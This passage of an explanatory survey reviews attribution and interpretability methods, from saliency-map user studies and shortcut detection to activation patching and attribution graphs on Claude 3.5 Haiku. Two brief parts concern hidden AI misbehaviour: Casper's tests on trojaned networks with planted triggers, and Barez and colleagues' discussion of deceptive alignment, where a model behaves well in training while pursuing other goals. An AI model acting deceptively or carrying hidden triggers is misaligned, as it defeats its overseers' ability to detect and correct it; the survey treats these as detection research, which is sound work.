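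The same ambiguity affects comparisons with regions drawn by experts. In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten conditions on chest X-rays. The Decoder reports that every method did worse than the radiologists with every diagnostic model tested, and that the researchers concluded the methods were not ready for widespread clinical use.

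That conclusion is sound for a doctor who wants a map to show where the disease is, but the maps may still have shown correctly what the models relied on. If a network recognises pneumonia by a hospital's mark, an accurate map should highlight the mark and will overlap poorly with a radiologist's outline of the lung. According to Zhou and colleagues, agreement with human judgement supports an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness.

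### Predicting what the model will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested what people had learned about a classifier rather than their accuracy at diagnosis, which depends on the disease as well as the model. Of the 1,150 people who took part online, about 720 passed the screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images, this time without attribution maps.

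Some participants studied the images without maps. Others had maps of what stands out in each image, which a program made without using the classifier. The remaining groups each had maps from one of six attribution methods, with about 30 people per group. The table gives some of these groups' prediction accuracy after the last round.

| Maps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
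|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Made without the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |

The husky classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's predictions of its output. Maps made without the classifier did not, so the benefit almost certainly came from information about the classifier. This is the best evidence from user studies that people can learn something true about a model from attribution maps.

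The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with the leaves, which came from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape, but the effect was smaller. No method helped with the foxes, where the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed there because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. For example, a map may highlight an animal's ears without showing whether the network responds to their width or their pointed tips.

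In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. With only three datasets, other differences between the tasks could explain the pattern. But the idea fits the failures on birds and dog breeds, where the classes also differ in small details of the same body parts.

The scores researchers use to compare methods poorly predicted how much a method helped users. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing the most important pixels and found, if anything, a weak negative relationship with usefulness. Nguyen and colleagues found that the overlap between a map and a hand-drawn box around the object had a correlation of at most 0.22 with users' accuracy. These results don't refute the faithfulness scores, since a map may be correct even if nobody can read it, but they do mean that a better score is no reason to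 expect better decisions.

### Finding a fault nobody has mentioned

An engineer who already suspects that a model relies on a watermark can test this directly by comparing the model's outputs with and without the mark. Attribution would be most valuable for faults that nobody suspects. Zhou and colleagues describe the usual procedure as training a model, drawing its attribution maps and having people check whether they highlight anything that shouldn't matter.

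Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature when the user doesn't know the feature in advance. They trained faulty models on images in which a small tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background identified one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the spurious feature to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

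They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on spurious features. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not warned: sound model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
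|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user chooses in advance, such as "stripes". It was the only method that led people to reject the faulty model, and only after a warning. People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, with or without a warning, but their median rating of 3 for the faulty model meant they were undecided.

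Attribution maps can raise false alarms by highlighting a tag in the image even when the model is sound. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using structural similarity, where 1 means identical. On dog breeds, the gradient maps scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the sound one. Seeing the tag highlighted would therefore tell a user almost nothing about which model was faulty, as in Clark and colleagues' watermark study. On images without the tag, the maps did not show users what to look for.

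*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations can reveal unknown spurious correlations. It measures how much explanations differ between faulty and sound models. The two views are compatible, because a detectable difference between two models' explanations is of little use to someone who has only one model and doesn't know whether it is sound.

### Two shortcuts found in practice

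Attribution has nevertheless helped to find real faults. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to an image classifier, and the maps for some horse pictures highlighted a photographer's mark in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset carried this mark. The classifier was an older type than today's deep networks, but engineers look for the same problem in X-ray models.

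The LRP map alone would have been weak evidence, since Clark and colleagues found that watermarks score highly whether or not they are informative. Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures, using the map to decide what to change. When they removed the watermark, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. These edits establish that the classifier used the watermark.

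Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found a similar fault in 2021 in models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The positive and negative cases in the training data came from different sources, so a model could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut. Attribution maps highlighted areas in the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the markers that label the left or right side of the body.

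Other evidence confirmed this. The models did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, which showed that they had learned something specific to the original sources. Image generators trained to turn positive X-rays into negative ones, and the reverse, altered the markers among other things. Swapping markers between images also changed the models' outputs. Neither the drop in accuracy nor the maps alone would have shown that the models relied on the markers.

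In both cases the shortcut was visible, small and easy to recognise as irrelevant. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps did poorly at revealing a blurred-background shortcut, even when the experimenters knew it was there. Such faults may be common in practice yet missing from any list of attribution's successes.

### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what counts as disagreement between attribution methods. They turned the answers into measures, such as the share of top-ranked features that two methods have in common and whether both methods give those features the same sign. Popular methods often disagreed, and practitioners often chose between them with ad hoc rules, such as trusting a favourite method.

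When attribution methods disagree, they may be measuring different things, as the gradient and occlusion do for min(x1, x2), and the engineer should then choose the one that fits the task rather than a favourite. If two methods are meant to measure the same thing, the engineer can change the input and see which one predicted the result. Methods that agree can also be wrong, since they may share a bias towards whatever stands out in the image.

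### Planted faults as an engineering test

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, complained in 2023 that papers on attribution often declare a method successful because its maps look good to the researchers, or use measures that don't matter to engineers. Casper proposed instead planting a fault in a network and checking whether a method finds it.

Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods from a standard software library on networks with trojans, faults that make a network give a chosen output whenever a small pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. They measured the average difference between each attribution map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually came closer to the mask than an edge detector did, but only one, a simple method from 2013, consistently came closer than a blank map.

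This is less serious than it sounds, because a map can be informative and still have a larger average error than a blank one. If a trigger covers 5% of the image, a blank map has an average error of 0.05. A map that scores the trigger 1 and everything else 0.1 has an error of 0.095, even though it scores the trigger ten times as high as the rest of the image. Casper grants that such a map can be informative, but replies that the blank map is easy to beat, because highlighting a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else would be enough.

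Casper also doubts that better maps would help much. Attribution describes a model's behaviour on inputs the engineer already has, so it can't reveal how the model will behave on very different ones. In Casper's view, an engineer could learn as much by looking through test inputs and noting which features go with which outputs.

The study by Colin and colleagues bears on Casper's claim. Its comparison group saw the same huskies and wolves with the classifier's outputs but no maps, and predicted 62.9% of new outputs correctly, against 84.1% for the Grad-CAM group. Maps can therefore help people predict outputs better than examples alone when the model follows a simple pattern that a person can recognise, although Casper's claim held for the foxes.

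Casper knew of one case in which attribution taught researchers something new about a model, a 2022 study by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues. They gave participants token attribution scores for a language classifier, which helped the participants find small edits to a text that would make the classifier fail. The work took a lot of human effort, and the search stayed close to the original texts. Barez and colleagues note that recent papers still call for interpretability research to make falsifiable claims and be more useful in applications.

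## Attribution to parts inside the network

Input attribution methods assign scores to inputs, such as pixels and words. The same formulas also work for hidden units, because a hidden unit has a value and a gradient too.

Networks A and B compute the smaller of two numbers in different ways. At (1, 3), the gradient, integrated gradients and the Shapley value each give the inputs the same scores in both networks, but the scores of the hidden units differ. In the table, each hidden unit's score is its activation, relative to a baseline of 0, times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

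| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) | x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1) |
| Activation of the hidden unit | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient with respect to the hidden unit | −1 | −1 |
| Score of the hidden unit | 0 | −2 |
| Score of the direct term | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

The scores still add up to the output, but they now show that A passes x1 straight through, while B starts from 3 and subtracts 2. They also stay the same when the weights are rescaled in a way that doesn't change the output. If an engineer doubles the weights into B's hidden unit and halves the weight out of it, the activation becomes 4, the gradient becomes −1/2, and the score stays at −2.

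Lundstrom and colleagues define an attribution by the function alone, but they add in a footnote that one could widen the definition to include the implementation.

### Integrated gradients for hidden units

Activation times gradient fails under saturation, just as gradient times input does. Suppose a hidden unit computes y = 2x, and the output equals y until y reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 1, y is 2 and the gradient with respect to y is 0, so y gets a score of 0 even though the output depends entirely on it.

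Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, solve this by carrying integrated gradients into the network. The input moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to x, and the chain rule splits each input feature's gradient into the parts that pass through each hidden unit. Adding up the parts that pass through unit y gives its *conductance*:

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

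The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to f(x) − f(x′), so completeness holds at every layer.

The formula looks expensive because it needs the gradient of every hidden unit with respect to every input feature. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a way around this. Along the path, xᵢ changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so summing over the input features just gives the rate at which y itself changes:

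Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂y × dy/dα dα

Conductance applies integrated gradients along the path that the hidden layer's activations follow as the input moves. That path is usually curved even though the input's path is straight. In practice, a computer takes small steps, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in y since the last one, and adds the results. In the saturated example, y rises from 0 to 2, and the gradient is 1 for the first half of the rise and 0 for the second, so the conductance is 1, which equals the full output. For the hidden units of A and B, conductance gives 0 and −2, as before.

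Dhamdhere and Sundararajan's team tested conductance on an Inception network with 5,484 filters, each detecting one pattern across the image. On 100 ImageNet photographs, they switched off filters in order of conductance, and the predicted class changed after an average of 3.7 filters. Another score averages the gradients along the path without accounting for how much the unit's activation changes. Switching off the ten filters that ranked highest on this score changed the prediction for only 5 of the 100 photographs.

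Dhamdhere and colleagues also switched off single filters and compared the drop in the logit with each score. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for plain activation times gradient. They point out that this test favours the simpler score, because removing one filter at a time is close to measuring a gradient.

Conductance has a form of implementation invariance, because it depends only on the function from the input to the hidden layer and the function from that layer to the output. Two networks that compute the same two functions in different ways get the same scores. Finding out what happens between two layers requires scoring the units between them.

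### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching measures the effect of an internal component by intervening on it. The experimenter runs the network on a clean input and on a corrupted one, then repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation copied from the clean run. If this restores the clean output, that component carries the information that the corruption destroyed.

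With (1, 3) as the clean input and (0, 3) as the corrupted one, the output falls from 1 to 0 in both A and B. In B, the hidden unit's activation is 2 in the clean run and 3 in the corrupted run. Copying the 2 into the corrupted run gives 3 − 2 = 1, which restores the clean output. In A, the hidden unit's activation is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing. The change in x1 reaches B's output through the hidden unit and A's output by the direct route.

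A language model may have thousands of components to test, and patching needs a separate run for each. Attribution patching, a method that Zhang and colleagues credit to Neel Nanda, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

effect of patching a ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) × ∂f/∂a

The gradient comes from the corrupted run. For B's hidden unit, the estimate is (2 − 3) × (−1) = 1, which is exact because the output is linear in that unit. The method works like gradient times input, with an activation from another run in place of zero, and it fails in the same cases. In the saturated example, copying y = 0 into a run where y is 2 would lower the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0.

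### Graphs of internal features

Even a correct score for a hidden unit may not help much, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore score internal features instead of units. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what is computed by the perceptron layers of a language model, which process each token position separately. Training penalises the transcoder for having many units active at once, so only a few are active at any moment. These often stand for something a person can name, such as a city or a rhyme.

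They then build an *attribution graph* for one prompt:

1. Put the transcoder in place of the perceptron layers, and add error terms for whatever it gets wrong, so that the result matches the original model exactly on this prompt.
2. Fix the attention weights and the scaling factors of the normalisation layers at the values they have on this prompt. Everything between one internal feature and the next is then linear.
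3. Draw an arrow from each active feature s to each later feature t, with the strength A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t). Here a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the gradient of t's input with respect to that activation.
4. Prune the graph. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten and gives up about 20% of the behaviour explained.

An arrow's strength is activation times gradient with a baseline of 0, the same score that separates A from B. Because the steps between internal features are linear, saturation can't distort an individual arrow's strength, and the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to the input it receives.

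*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". An input attribution can give scores to "capital", "state" and "Dallas", but not to Texas, because the word isn't in the prompt. High scores for those three words would fit equally well whether the model first works out the state or has memorised a similar sentence.

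In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut that skips the intermediate step. Lindsey's team checked this in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital stayed about the same, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model's answer depends on a representation of the state.

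The predictions are not always this good. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change, but only sometimes predicted the new digit.

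Some graphs leave out the interesting step. Asked to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but it didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. That seems to happen in the attention layers, whose weights the method treats as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

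Labelling the internal features can also introduce errors. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at texts that activate it, so the label depends on which texts they have. Ameisen's team found that they had mislabelled several features from examples even for addition, where they could check every case. One feature they took to mean "the sum ends in 5" responded specifically to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

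### Where a network looks and what it does there

The Dallas example illustrates an objection that predates attribution graphs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a saliency map can show which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky has essentially the same saliency map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". A user who saw only the map for the correct class would think it explained the classification.

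The maps match partly because of the method, since other methods do produce different maps for different classes. But the objection would apply even to a perfect map. If the two classes depend on the same pixels in different ways, a reader may not be able to work out the difference from a score for each pixel.

Rudin recommends that people stop using black boxes for serious decisions rather than try to look inside them. COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending, was no more accurate than a three-rule model based on age and past crimes. Rudin also argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would be the model itself. That seems too strong for attribution, since the gradient at an image can leave out a great deal about the network without being false.

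The argument is more serious for methods that explain a model by building another one. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A transcoder could mislead in the same way, by reproducing the original model's activations but computing them differently. A test in the original model, like the swap of Texas for California, is therefore stronger evidence than the graph itself.

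Mechanistic researchers conclude from the limits of input attribution that they should study the model's internals. Anthropic says that talking to a model can reveal only so much, and continues, "So we look inside." Barez and colleagues apply this reasoning to safety. They argue that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and training on human feedback are not robust to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals.

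A hidden difference like the one between A and B can't cause a wrong answer, so the safety argument has to be about untried inputs. If researchers know how a model reaches its answers, they may be able to predict what it will do in situations they can't test. The work on Dallas and Oakland is a small example of such a prediction, although a deceptive model would be a much harder case. Barez and colleagues themselves say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for such failures.

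### One calculation, three questions

Zhang and colleagues support their view that input, training-data and component attribution are one problem by matching up the methods technique by technique.

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace one item | Occlusion | Leave out an example and retrain | Activation patching |
| Average over combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
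| Use a first-order gradient | Gradient times input | Compare the gradients of a training and a test example | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The parallels are useful because the known faults of input attribution methods carry over. Saturation, for example, affects attribution patching as well as gradient times input. The concern about half-faded photographs also applies to combinations of activations that no real input produces.

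Although the three kinds of score share a formula, they measure different things, so one can't be used in place of another. Removing a word tests how the network responds to a different input. Removing a training example produces a different network. Patching a hidden unit puts the network into a state it might never reach on its own, which is how the method can separate A from B.

### Whether mechanisms are worth looking for

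Some critics doubt that the search for mechanisms will produce useful results. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares a large model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking individual molecules. A model's weights can fill terabytes, and the article argues that its behaviour probably can't be compressed into a paragraph. Compression also loses rare cases first, and these are often the dangerous ones.

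The article supports this with two examples from Google DeepMind. Researchers there spent months finding the units that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and those units did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 the company gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into many rarely active internal features. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

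Saliency maps are a weaker example than the others on AI Frontiers' list of failures. AI Frontiers includes them because they barely change when a network's weights are randomized, but that is true of guided backpropagation and not of the plain gradient. Neither method is mechanistic in the usual sense.

The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because a graph for one prompt, pruned until a person can read it, is a poor tool for finding behaviour that occurs once in a million prompts. Representation engineering, the article's alternative, also works with a model's internals, but it involves finding patterns across many units and adjusting them without tracing each step. So the dispute is more about how much detail to look for inside a model than about whether to look there.

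Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the charge that mechanistic work has to start from the smallest parts. Biologists explain mechanisms in cells, organs and whole ecosystems, and none of these levels is the only real one. Williams and colleagues add that behaviour remains essential evidence about a model's algorithm, especially unusual errors that one algorithm would make and another wouldn't.

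### Random networks and rival circuits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods for looking inside networks produce results similar to those of a 2009 brain-scanning study. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that appeared to predict the people's emotions, because they had run thousands of statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran.

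In one experiment, a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and its activations were averaged over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in those activations were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted this better than chance.

The model had random weights and had learned nothing about reviews. But a random network still gives different words different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with praise. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present in the activations, not that the network uses it. Like an attribution map, the probe's result may describe the data rather than the model.

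Other methods have the same weakness. The paper cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful internal features in random transformers. It also cites studies of toy networks, some with random weights, that found several incompatible circuits for one behaviour. A *circuit* is a set of components supposed to produce the behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues trace most of these problems to a lack of *identifiability*. An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation fits the same observations. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two hidden activations, h1 and h2, and both are 3. An experimenter who keeps h1 and sets h2 to 0 still gets 3, and may conclude that h1 is the circuit. Another could make the same case for h2. A third, who sets each activation to 0 in turn and sees no change in the output, may conclude that neither matters.

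Switching off both would settle this example, but the number of combinations to test doubles with every added unit. Large models also have this kind of redundancy. Méloux's team cites a 2023 study of a "hydra effect", in which removing apparently important components didn't change the behaviour because other routes also produced it.

A partial remedy is to run every analysis on a randomised copy of the network as well and report only the effects that exceed those in the copy, much as Adebayo and colleagues did for attribution maps. For probes, this removed some false findings and made the remaining effects much smaller. Méloux and colleagues call it a very low bar, since an explanation can pass this test without being the only one that fits. They would judge an explanation by how well it predicts the effects of new interventions. Williams and colleagues reach a similar view from philosophy,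 and doubt that a network has one true decomposition.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, ran that kind of test on internal attribution. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and trained two probes on those features, one linear and one a small neural network, to recognise positive and negative film reviews. They computed SHAP scores for the features and averaged them over 2,000 sentences. Then they *steered* GPT-2 by raising one feature's activation at a time, and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

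The table gives the rank correlation between the SHAP scores and the effects of steering for 116 features.

| Probe | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.256 | −0.054 (not significant) |
| Small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 (not significant) |

A correlation of 0.279 accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranks. SHAP, integrated gradients and activation times gradient agreed with one another much better on the neural network probe, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Agreement between methods was therefore not evidence that they had found the features that were important in GPT-2.

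The result for direction is less damaging than it looks. For the linear probe, a feature's averaged score is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the test sentences and in a set of background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so this difference should be close to zero and its sign is largely due to chance. The signs of the probe's weights are meaningful, and the weights had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effect.

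The scores also explain the probes, while the steering acts on GPT-2. SHAP is exact for a linear probe, so the low correlation there can't come from errors in computing the scores. The low correlation is better evidence that a probe can rely on different features from the model it reads. Attribution through a model's own computation has predicted the effects of interventions better. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, the influence of one internal feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first feature, though the graphs' predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

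Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP picked out the internal features whose activations had changed, with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, the AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance. They suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly, so none stands out. Similarly, in the watermark experiments, pixel scores could highlight a watermark that was present but not one that was missing.
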